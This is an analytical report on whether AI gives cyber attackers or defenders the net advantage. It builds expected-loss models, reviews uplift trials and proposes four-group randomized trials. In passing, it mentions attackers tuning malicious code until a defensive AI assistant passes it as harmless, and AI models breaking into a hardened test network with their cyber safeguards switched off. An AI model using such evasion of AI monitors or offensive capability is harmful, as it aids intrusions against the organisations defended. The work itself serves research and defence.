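| | Alerts investigated | Attacks undetected | Attackers' success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
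| No AI | 37% | 70.8% | 30% | $2.12m |
| AI for defenders only | 48% | 62.0% | 30% | $1.86m |
| AI for both sides | 48% | 62.0% | 36% | $2.23m |
| AI for both sides, defenders' recall falls to 0.70 | 48% | 66.4% | 36% | $2.39m |

When only defenders have AI, the undetected share falls from 0.708 to 0.620, and expected loss falls by 12%. Attackers cancel this gain if AI multiplies their success rate by 0.708 / 0.620 = 1.14, here from 30% to about 34%. The table uses a factor of 1.2, so expected loss ends up 5% higher than without AI.

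The break-even factor doesn't depend on the invented inputs. If s is the share of alerts investigated at the start and r is recall, it equals

(1 − s × r) / (1 − s × r / (1 − f)).

The defenders' gain is sensitive to mistakes. If over-reliance on the assistant cuts recall from 0.79 to 0.70, the break-even factor drops to 1.07. Bono calculated a recall of 0.70 for analysts who read only the emails flagged by a less accurate agent, though the difference from 0.79 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). The gain disappears if recall falls by the same fraction as the time per alert, which in this example means a 23% fall, to 0.61.

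RAND reports its results in percentage points, which have to be converted to a factor. An 18-point gain multiplies success by 2.8 if attackers start at 10% and by 1.36 if they start at 50%. Even if they started at 82%, the highest rate that allows an 18-point gain, the factor would be 1.22, still above the break-even of 1.14. The 5-point gain among technical participants exceeds the break-even only if they started below about 36%. But most of RAND's differences were not statistically significant.

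### Whether the saved time goes to alerts

The example assumes that analysts spend every saved minute investigating more alerts. In the Ponemon survey, 57% of respondents said AI frees analysts for higher-priority work, which may not involve alerts. Techzine reports that security staff set important tasks aside at least two days a week to deal with alerts, so they may well spend the saved time on those tasks. If half the saved time goes to other work, the share of alerts investigated rises only to 43%, and the break-even factor falls to 1.07.

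Working analysts also don't use the assistant for everything. According to Techzine, AI accounts for 17% of the workload on average. If that means people use an assistant on 17% of their work and save 23% of the time on that work, their overall saving is 4%, and the break-even factor is 1.02. Vectra AI (2026) concludes from its survey that AI has taken over some of the work but has not yet measurably improved response speed. This finding goes somewhat against the company's interest, since it sells AI detection tools, but it is still only a survey result.

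The 23% figure is also doubtful because it comes from work on two known attacks, and an assistant could save more or less time on harmless alerts.

However, the formula counts an attack only as stopped or not, so it leaves out the damage that a faster response can prevent when an attack gets through. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 average of 48 minutes for "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. An analyst who opens the alert after 40 minutes instead of an hour might confine the intruder to one machine.

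### Whether the extra alerts contain attacks

The example also spreads attacks evenly across alerts, but analysts start with the alerts that look most serious. Suppose the 37% they already investigate contains 90% of the attacks. The extra 11% of alerts then adds fewer than 2% of the attacks, undetected attacks fall by only 5%, and the break-even factor is 1.05.

Estimates of how many attacks are among the neglected alerts vary widely. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts, based on 25 million alerts that the security company Intezer analysed. Schonberg estimates that this amounts to about 50 real threats a year that nobody investigates at a typical organisation. Intezer sells a system that investigates every alert, and Schonberg uses the figure to argue for doing so. But by the same figure,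 more than 99% of incidents began as higher-rated alerts. If the team's 37% included all of those, the saved time would reduce undetected attacks by less than 1%.

By contrast, Casoria and colleagues model a SOC in which 850 of 1,000 daily alerts are low-severity and 15% of those are real, so low-severity alerts account for 128 of the 208 real incidents each day (62%). They took these shares from their own experience, and senior practitioners reviewed the figures. Part of the gap between 1% and 62% may come from different definitions, since an alert can need an analyst's attention without being a serious attack.

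An attack often triggers more than one alert, which helps the defenders. If every attack raises three alerts and analysts have an independent chance of catching each one, the undetected share falls from 35% to 24%, and the break-even factor rises to 1.48. In practice, the chances are not fully independent, because whatever makes an analyst dismiss one alert may also make them dismiss the next.

### Attempts, attack steps and rare large losses

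The break-even factor applies to the product of the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success. If AI raises each of the three by 5%, expected loss before detection rises by 16%, which is more than the defenders gained.

Attempts could rise because each attacker works faster or because more people try. Novices in RAND's study who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, so an attacker with limited time might attempt twice as many. But new attackers are usually less skilled, so multiplying average rates can mislead. Suppose 100 attempts by skilled attackers succeed 30% of the time, and AI draws in 100 attempts by beginners who succeed 5% of the time. Attempts double, but successful attacks rise only from 30 to 35, a factor of 1.17.

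Making each of an attack's five steps 2.7% more likely to work makes the whole attack 14% more likely to succeed, which is enough to cancel the defenders' gain. A trial would need thousands of participants to detect a 2.7% gain on any one step.

The loss per success may be the hardest input to estimate, because a few very expensive attacks can dominate the average. Suppose 99 of 100 successful attacks cost $50,000 each and one costs $20 million, for a total of about $25 million. If AI lets attackers carry out two $20 million attacks instead of one, and the number of successful attacks stays at 100, the total rises by 80%, to about $45 million. No trial with a few hundred volunteers can show whether AI makes such attacks more common.

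### Which input matters most

The table changes one defensive assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change to the example | Fall in undetected attacks | Break-even attacker factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 1.14 |
| Analysts use the assistant on only 17% of their work | 2% | 1.02 |
| The investigated alerts already contain 90% of attacks | 5% | 1.05 |
| Half the saved time goes to other work | 6% | 1.07 |
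| Recall falls to 0.70 | 6% | 1.07 |
| The team starts by investigating 50% of alerts | 20% | 1.24 |
| Each attack raises three independent alerts | 33% | 1.48 |
| Time per alert falls by 50% | 41% | 1.70 |
| AI reads every alert, and analysts check what it flags | 67% | 3.04 |

The last row changes the result most, because the AI filters the alerts instead of only helping people get through the queue faster. It uses figures from *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 harmless cases. The paper gives 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts. With about 3,000 alerts a day, 1% of them real attacks, the agent would flag roughly 820. The team in the example can handle 1,100, so it could check them all. Even if its analysts recognised only 79% of the real attacks among the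 flagged alerts, the team would catch 77% of all attacks, compared with 29% without AI.

That result is probably too favourable to the defenders. More than half of the benchmark's cases were real attacks, far more than in a normal queue, and real attackers could look for behaviour that the agent tends to clear. Still, the calculation suggests that a trial measuring how much faster analysts work with an assistant leaves out most of what AI could do for a SOC. The corresponding uncertainty for attackers is how often they cause the rare, very expensive losses.

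### Published models of attackers' gains

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the attackers' half of the calculation in dollars of damage per year. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments, using the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. For each kind, it first estimates the risk with little or no AI, then how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular security tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same procedure for AI risks in general.

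Nine human experts supplied the estimates for ransomware against small firms, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. The researchers sampled from the experts' ranges to get a distribution of possible losses. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 raised expected losses. None of the four numbers was the largest cause of the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause, partly because the simulated experts thought police attention and limited infrastructure would hold attackers back.

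The ransomware scenario shows how uncertain the results are. Human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts' ranges also skewed further toward extreme losses as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also leave out defenders' use of AI, partly because they expect attackers to adopt it faster, so their totals do not subtract any losses that defenders' AI might prevent.

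### What the time is worth to a SOC

Casoria and colleagues do the opposite and estimate only the defenders' costs. In their model, an assistant's answer is right with probability E. A right answer takes the analyst a fraction η of the usual time, including checking. After a wrong answer, the analyst redoes the task and also loses an extra fraction β. The average time per task, relative to working without AI, is

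E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β).

The researchers set both η and β at 0.75, drawing partly on Microsoft's trials for η. At 92% accuracy, the assisted time is 0.83 of the unassisted time, so the 25% saving shrinks to 17%. At 75% accuracy the saving is zero, and below that, work takes longer with the assistant. With the 17% saving, the break-even factor for attackers in the earlier example would be 1.09. The model may count some corrections twice, because the trial times already include any corrections participants made.

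Casoria and colleagues ran the model thousands of times with varying inputs for a SOC that gets 1,000 alerts a day. Most set-ups lost money. Accurate commercial models paid off reliably only when set-up costs were below about 10% of the original staff costs and the other inputs were fairly certain. Running a model on rented hardware usually cost more than it saved, and the price of a commercial model hardly affected the result. The accuracy figures came from multiple-choice tests of 71 models, many now obsolete, so current models would probably do better.

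If AI did the work without an analyst checking each answer, the SOC could afford set-up costs of 80–90% of its original staff costs. But a wrong answer could then go unnoticed and lead to a breach. At the average American breach cost of $10.22 million, one extra breach about every seven years would cancel out the savings, which implies savings of about $1.4 million a year.

That threshold is useful, but the model assumes that analysts working without AI miss nothing. In the earlier example, they fail to catch 71% of attacks, mostly because they never open the alert. A fair test of full automation would count the breaches it adds minus those it prevents.

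The model also counts saved time only as lower staff costs. A SOC can use a saved hour to cut its payroll or to investigate more alerts, but not both, so a company that reports the savings from a smaller team can't also claim the 12% fall in undetected attacks.

### A head start for defenders

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use a game that includes both sides to study how long an AI developer should give defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone. The developer first chooses the length of the head start. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws, each taking one action per week. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch once it ships, and build a working attack.

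Each action's chance of success depends on the player's model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, the weekly chance is 31% for finding a flaw and 26% for building an attack. An action with a weekly success probability of p takes 1/p weeks on average, so an attacker with Mythos needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7 weeks. A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, the attack takes about 12 weeks, and the defender usually ships first.

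This explains the main result. Giving both sides Mythos instead of the much older GPT-4o raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changes the damage, while giving it to defenders first reduces the damage. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, about a fifth.

The 168-day figure is much less certain than the finding that some head start is best. It assumes two flaws, and with one flaw the best window is 84 days. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what each week's delay costs the developer, so they chose a value, and a higher one shortens the window. The weekly probabilities come from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. When the researchers varied those probabilities within the experts' range of disagreement, some head start was still best in 95% of runs for Mythos and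 in at least 80% for each earlier release.

### Money, attacks or lives

The three models give their results in different units and include different people's use of AI:

| Model | Unit | Whose AI use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Dollars of damage per year | Attackers | Losses rise in seven of nine scenarios |
| Casoria and colleagues | Dollars of SOC costs | Defenders | Most set-ups lose money |
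| Landolt and colleagues | Abstract units of damage | Both | A 168-day head start cuts attack frequency by about a fifth |

Adding the two dollar results would not give a net estimate, because one is damage to victims and the other is a security team's running costs. Landolt and colleagues' units have no dollar value, although they note that putting monetary values on damage and delay would convert their result to dollars.

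Counting successful attacks avoids putting a price on harm, and it is closest to what attacker trials measure. But a $500 theft and a week-long hospital shutdown each count as one attack. Measuring harm in money separates the two and allows comparison with the cost of a safeguard, but it requires putting a price on a delayed operation or a death. Lives are the natural unit for biological attacks, where the main fear is mass death, but they would leave out nearly all the harm from fraud and data theft. None of the three models counts lives, and nobody has measured the steps between a better score on a biology test and deaths in an outbreak. Combining computer security and biosecurity in one figure would need all of those missing estimates, plus an exchange rate between money and lives.

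### Who bears the harm

A single total can also improve while most organizations become worse off. For example, one large company might investigate 80% of its alerts and expect to lose $10 million a year, while 50 small firms have no security analysts and expect to lose $100,000 each. This could happen if AI cuts the time per alert by 23% and multiplies attackers' success rate by 1.2.

The large company can now investigate every alert, and its expected loss falls to about $6.8 million even though the attackers have improved. The small firms have no analysts whose time AI could save, so their total expected loss rises 20%, from $5 million to $6 million. Expected loss across all 51 firms falls 14%, from $15 million to $12.8 million, but the 50 small firms are worse off.

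Murray and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen with ransomware. In their models, AI increases the number of attackers targeting small firms but barely changes the number targeting large ones. The pattern is less clear for attacks on infrastructure, where the number of attackers grows more for large targets.

Landolt and colleagues treat all defenders as one player, so their result can't show this kind of difference. In practice, early access goes to selected organisations. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and the fixes protect anyone who installs the update. A small company that runs its own unusual software gets no such help, and it faces attackers who have the new model once the head start ends.

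Calculating expected loss separately for large firms, small firms and public services would show who gains and who loses, but it needs separate estimates of alerts, recall and attacks for each group, and surveys of SOCs don't cover organisations without one. Even a rough total can be useful, because, as Murray and colleagues argue, publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. In the worked example, someone who rejects the 12% improvement has to say whether they doubt the time saving, the recall, where the saved time goes or how attacks are spread across alerts.

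## Whether paired trials could give a net estimate

The data for estimating net harm currently come from unrelated studies. The professionals in Microsoft's study used a GPT-4 assistant, while the volunteers in RAND's used the leading models of late 2025, so a gap between the results could come from differences in the models, people or tasks rather than a real advantage for defenders or attackers. Researchers could avoid this problem by planning the defender and attacker trials together.

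### A matched pair of trials

A matched pair is a defender trial and an attacker trial that researchers build alike so that they can compare the results. In computer security, five things should match:

- **Model and date:** both trials use the same version of the same AI system in the same weeks.
- **Network:** attackers try to break into a simulated company, and defenders protect an identical copy of it.
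- **Comparison group:** both control groups follow the same rule, such as "any tool except AI".
- **Skill:** attackers and defenders have similar experience, which a test before the trial could check.
- **Outcome:** both trials count the same event, such as an attacker reaching the customer database within eight hours.

In the attacker trial, volunteers with or without AI would attack the network while a standard team without AI guards it. In the defender trial, volunteers with or without AI would guard the network against a standard team of attackers without AI. Suppose attackers reach the database in 40% of sessions when nobody has AI. If AI for attackers raises this to 60% and AI for defenders lowers it to 30%, the gains are 20 percentage points for attackers and 10 for defenders. Because both trials measure how often attackers reach the database, researchers can compare the gains without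 converting minutes saved into attacks stopped.

The network also has to be reset before each trial. When Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to AI agents, one model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. A volunteer could likewise benefit from traces an earlier participant left on the network.

### The four-group design

A matched pair of trials measures each side's gain against opponents without AI, but after a public release both sides can use the model. A stronger design randomly assigns AI access to attackers and defenders separately in each session, which gives four groups. The success rates below are invented.

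| Attacks that succeed | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 40% | 30% |
| Attackers with AI | 60% | 35% |

Someone with only the matched pair would add the attackers' 20 points, subtract the defenders' 10 and predict that 50% of attacks succeed when both sides have AI. The true figure in this example is 35%, so AI helps the defenders overall, although the matched pair suggests it helps the attackers. The 15-point error is the interaction, which is how much one side's gain from AI depends on whether the other side has it. AI raises the attackers' success rate by 20 points against unassisted defenders but by only 5 against assisted ones.

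Fewer attacks could succeed than the matched pair of trials predicts if attackers with AI work fast but leave many traces that the defenders' AI assistant reads easily. Attackers might instead use AI to rewrite malicious code until the assistant passes it as harmless, and then more attacks would succeed than predicted.

Multiplying the two effects, as the formula for expected loss does, gives 40% × 1.5 × 0.75 = 45%, which is also wrong here. Both calculations assume that one side's AI has the same effect whether or not the other side has AI, and testing that assumption requires sessions in which both sides have it.

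Each group also matches a situation that developers and governments have to consider. The group in which only defenders have AI resembles an early-access programme such as Project Glasswing, and the group in which both sides have it resembles a public release to organisations that use the model well. The group in which only attackers have AI represents organisations that don't adopt it.

The four results can be combined with an adoption rate. If every attacker has AI and a share w of attacks hit organisations that also have it, the overall success rate in the example is

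60% − 25% × w.

This falls to the original 40% only when w is 0.8, so attackers would gain overall until four fifths of their targets used AI, even though AI favours defenders when both sides have it. Attackers who can pick their targets would also avoid organisations with AI, so adoption might have to exceed 80%.

### How many people it would take

For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of sessions needed in each group is about

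(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 40% one requires 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 sessions per group.

RAND's trial had about 78 people per group, so the smallest gap it could reliably detect was a little over 20 points. If half of them were novices, the smallest detectable gap among novices was about 30 points, and the estimate on the easiest chain was 18. The problem is worse for a matched pair of trials, because subtracting one uncertain gain from another combines their errors. Two trials of RAND's size would give a net estimate with a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

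Detecting an interaction takes four times as many sessions as detecting an average effect of the same size, a rule of thumb that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also gives. In a four-group trial, researchers estimate the average effect of the attackers' AI by comparing half of the sessions with the other half. To estimate the interaction, they subtract one gap between groups from another, and each gap uses only half of the sessions. Each gap therefore has twice the variance of the average-effect estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again.

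| What the trial should detect | Total sessions |
|---|---|
| One side's AI changes attackers' success by 10 points | about 710 |
| The same, at the stricter 0.005 level for new claims | about 1,200 |
| A 10-point gain in each trial of a matched pair | about 1,410 |
| A 10-point interaction in a four-group trial | about 2,800 |
| A 5-point interaction in a four-group trial | about 11,300 |

Each session needs an attacker and a defender, so 2,800 sessions would need 5,600 people if everyone took part once. At eight hours each, that is about 25 years of full-time work.

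One cheaper design would have each attacker-defender pair meet four times, once in each condition, on different networks and in random order. If half of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between pairs, about 350 pairs could detect a 10-point interaction. But people learn from one session to the next, and they keep what they learned from an AI system when they later work without it.

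Researchers could also skip estimating the interaction and compare only two conditions, one in which both sides have AI and one in which neither does. This comparison directly measures the net effect of giving both sides AI, and it takes about 710 sessions to detect a 10-point change. It can't show which side's AI caused the change or what would happen if defenders got access early.

If the two sides' gains nearly cancel out, it is hard to tell even which side gained more. Detecting a net change of 3 points would take about 3,800 sessions per group. But a trial with 353 sessions per group would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could still rule out a large shift in either direction.

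### What researchers have tried

No AI safety institute, research organisation or AI developer appears to have run a four-group trial with people on both sides. Some experiments come close but use only AI agents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) first ran an AI attacker on undefended practice networks, where it took over every machine. The researchers then ran AI attackers on other networks, with and without AI defenders, which covers the two groups in which attackers have AI.

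Two papers with the same main title use contests in which teams attack each other's systems while protecting their own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) varies which teams' agents receive strategic guidance from a game-theoretic model. This is close to a four-group design, but every team has AI throughout. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compares AI agents in the attacking and defending roles. Defenders succeeded 23.9% of the time when success also required keeping the service running, and 15.2% when it required stopping every intrusion. By either standard, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers'. A net estimate would therefore depend considerably on what counts as a successful defence.

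Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied both AI attack and AI defence, but separately. AISI acknowledges that the simulated networks on which it tests AI attackers lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff spent two weeks testing whether models could find security mistakes in the institute's own cloud systems. That was a case study on a different network, so its results can't be paired with those of the attack tests.

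RAND has made the most direct proposals. Aguirre and colleagues want researchers to standardise tests of attackers' uplift and regulators to make developers report how much uplift their models provide. Sperisen and colleagues call for networks with active defenders, which could host a four-group trial.

In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people defended a simulated cloud network, with data on each of its six nodes, against an automated attacker. In each of 40 rounds, the person chose one node to guard and the attacker chose one to attack, and the attack succeeded only if they chose different nodes. Everyone saw the payoffs and the result of each round. Half also saw forecasts, from a model of the attacker, of how the attack was likely to move through the network.

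People with the forecasts protected 85.9% of the data on average, compared with 85.3% for people without them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The scale left little room for a larger difference, because the attacker could take at most one node per round. Guarding nodes at random against an attacker who also chose at random would protect 86.1% on average, and the attacker chose mostly at random in the first ten rounds.

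The study has other limits, most of which Aref and colleagues acknowledge. Workers picked one of two job listings on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, so assignment to groups was not random. With 40 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, about three times the size of the one it found. The participants worked in software and IT, and the researchers want to repeat the study with professional defenders. The forecasts came from a small learning algorithm and recommended no action, so they were quite unlike an AI assistant in a SOC. Everyone faced the same kind of attacker, so the study could not measure interactions.

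### The case for trying

Without such trials, judgments about AI's net effect rest on opinion. Cybersecurity Dive reports a survey in which more than eight in ten experts thought AI would very likely improve every kind of cyber defence they were asked about, while 57% thought it was helping attackers more in the near term. Many of the experts must hold both views, and a survey can't show how they weighed one against the other.

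Official assessments also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* forecasts more risk at first and, with investment and coordination, stronger security in the long run. If that is right, a net estimate will change sign over time, and only repeated measurements could show when.

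Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, that whether AI favours attackers or defenders varies from tool to tool, and that researchers can measure the advantage. Withers wants evaluations to account for the net effect of abilities that serve both attack and defence. Paired trials could test some of Withers's predictions, including that attackers will gain as the best models become expensive to run, because a defender has to cover a whole network while an attacker can concentrate on one part. A trial could give each side the same computing budget, say $1,000. An attacker could spend it all on one machine, while a defender with 50 machines would have $20 for each.

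A rough answer would also be useful. If a trial found that attackers gained only when defenders lacked the model, a developer would have a reason to give defenders a head start. If attackers gained even when both sides had it, a head start would only delay the harm, and the developer would need stronger safeguards.

### Objections, and which ones better design can meet

Volunteers who play attackers in a trial aren't criminals, so their results may not carry over to real attacks. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes a researcher running a cybersecurity study who worries that if the set-up is unrealistic, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Researchers can deal with differences in skill by recruiting both students and penetration testers, who break into systems for a living with the owners' permission, and reporting each group's results separately.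 Another interviewee suggests asking experts before a trial what each possible result would imply about the real world, so that nobody adjusts the interpretation afterwards.

Attackers' motives are harder to reproduce. No trial can recreate the fear of prison, the prospect of a large ransom or months of persistence. The effect of volunteers' weaker motivation may partly cancel out in the comparison, since it applies both with and without AI, but not if AI mainly helps people who would otherwise give up. Like RAND's trial, a paired trial would also miss any rise in the number of people who attempt attacks.

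Both sides also adapt, so a result from one afternoon may not last. In the study by Aref and colleagues, people who had just failed to stop an attack returned to the node they had been guarding only 8–13% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. An attacker who noticed this could strike that node next. The ranking also changed during the session. Automated defenders were ahead in rounds 11–20, and people were ahead in the last 20 rounds. Trials can have the same teams meet repeatedly and report early and late sessions separately. This captures adaptation over days, but not over the months in which criminals share methods and companies replace their software.

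*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that real defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. By September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, a constraint attackers don't face.

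Designers can build much of what attackers and defenders face in practice into a trial. Defenders could have to wait an hour for approval before changing a system, and lose points whenever they take a service offline. Attackers could choose when to strike during a long session, one of the advantages listed in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. A trial can't measure the adoption rate, which has to come from surveys or from software makers' data on installed patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines the balance for organisations that lag behind in technology, where the adoption rate matters most. For them, the relevant trial group is the one in which only attackers have AI.

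Results go out of date quickly. RAND published its trial four months after it ended, and by then AI agents could solve every challenge in it. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't rerun a human trial on a new model as easily as an automated test, because they have to recruit new people. Their interviewees suggest shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost of building simulated networks. Researchers could then reuse the network, tasks and scoring and replace only the model. They would still need a new control group occasionally, since people get better at using AI and ordinary tools change. Reuse would make trials faster and cheaper to repeat, but the estimates would still describe a model that its developer may soon replace.

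The strongest objection is that AI working alone may make human trials pointless. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

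If an agent attacks better than a volunteer who uses it, researchers can use agents as the attackers. That would make trials cheaper, because half of the participants would be software. Researchers could also run thousands of sessions between AI attackers and AI defenders to search for interactions before paying any human participants. At $50 a session, for example, 2,800 sessions would cost $140,000.

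The defending side would still need people to approve changes, judge what is normal for the company and keep services running. The groups without AI need people too. The objection is therefore a good reason to stop testing volunteer attackers against undefended networks, but a weak reason to drop trials of defenders.

Secrecy would remain a problem. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. A four-group trial would be even more sensitive, because its results would show which attacks get past defenders who have AI. Researchers could publish success rates and keep the methods confidential, but outsiders could then check less of the work.

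Biology has no equivalent of the simulated network. An attacker trial ends with a written plan or a laboratory sample, and a defender trial begins with patients or test results. Linking the two would require estimating how an outbreak would spread, so the result would depend mostly on the disease model. Matched pairs of trials could still use the same AI system, date and rules for comparison groups, but they would not produce a single net figure.

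### What a usable result would look like

A single net figure would have to average over attacks that differ in frequency and cost, and the choice of weights could determine whether the figure is positive or negative. Ranges for each kind of task and level of skill would be more useful. The table uses invented numbers to show what a trial might report. Each entry is the share of attacks that succeed when both sides have the model minus the share that succeed when neither does, in percentage points.

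| Attacker's task | Novice attackers | Professional attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee by email | −8 to +3 | −10 to +1 |
| Breaking in through an unpatched flaw | +12 to +30 | +2 to +15 |
| Moving through the network unnoticed | −5 to +12 | −14 to −3 |

On these figures, a developer could reasonably restrict help with exploiting known flaws and leave the model's other security abilities available. A security agency would have reason to push for faster patching. A larger trial might be worthwhile where the range includes zero.

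The ranges should also allow for uncertainty about adoption. In the earlier example, if between 30% and 70% of targets have AI, attackers' overall success rate lies between 42.5% and 52.5%, compared with 40% before anyone had it. They gain across that whole range, so a government could act on the result without knowing the exact adoption rate.

Researchers should report each result with the model's name, the date, and an expiry date. They could cheaply run every new model alone on the same network, and repeat the trial with people only when a model completes attacks or stops intrusions that its predecessor could not.
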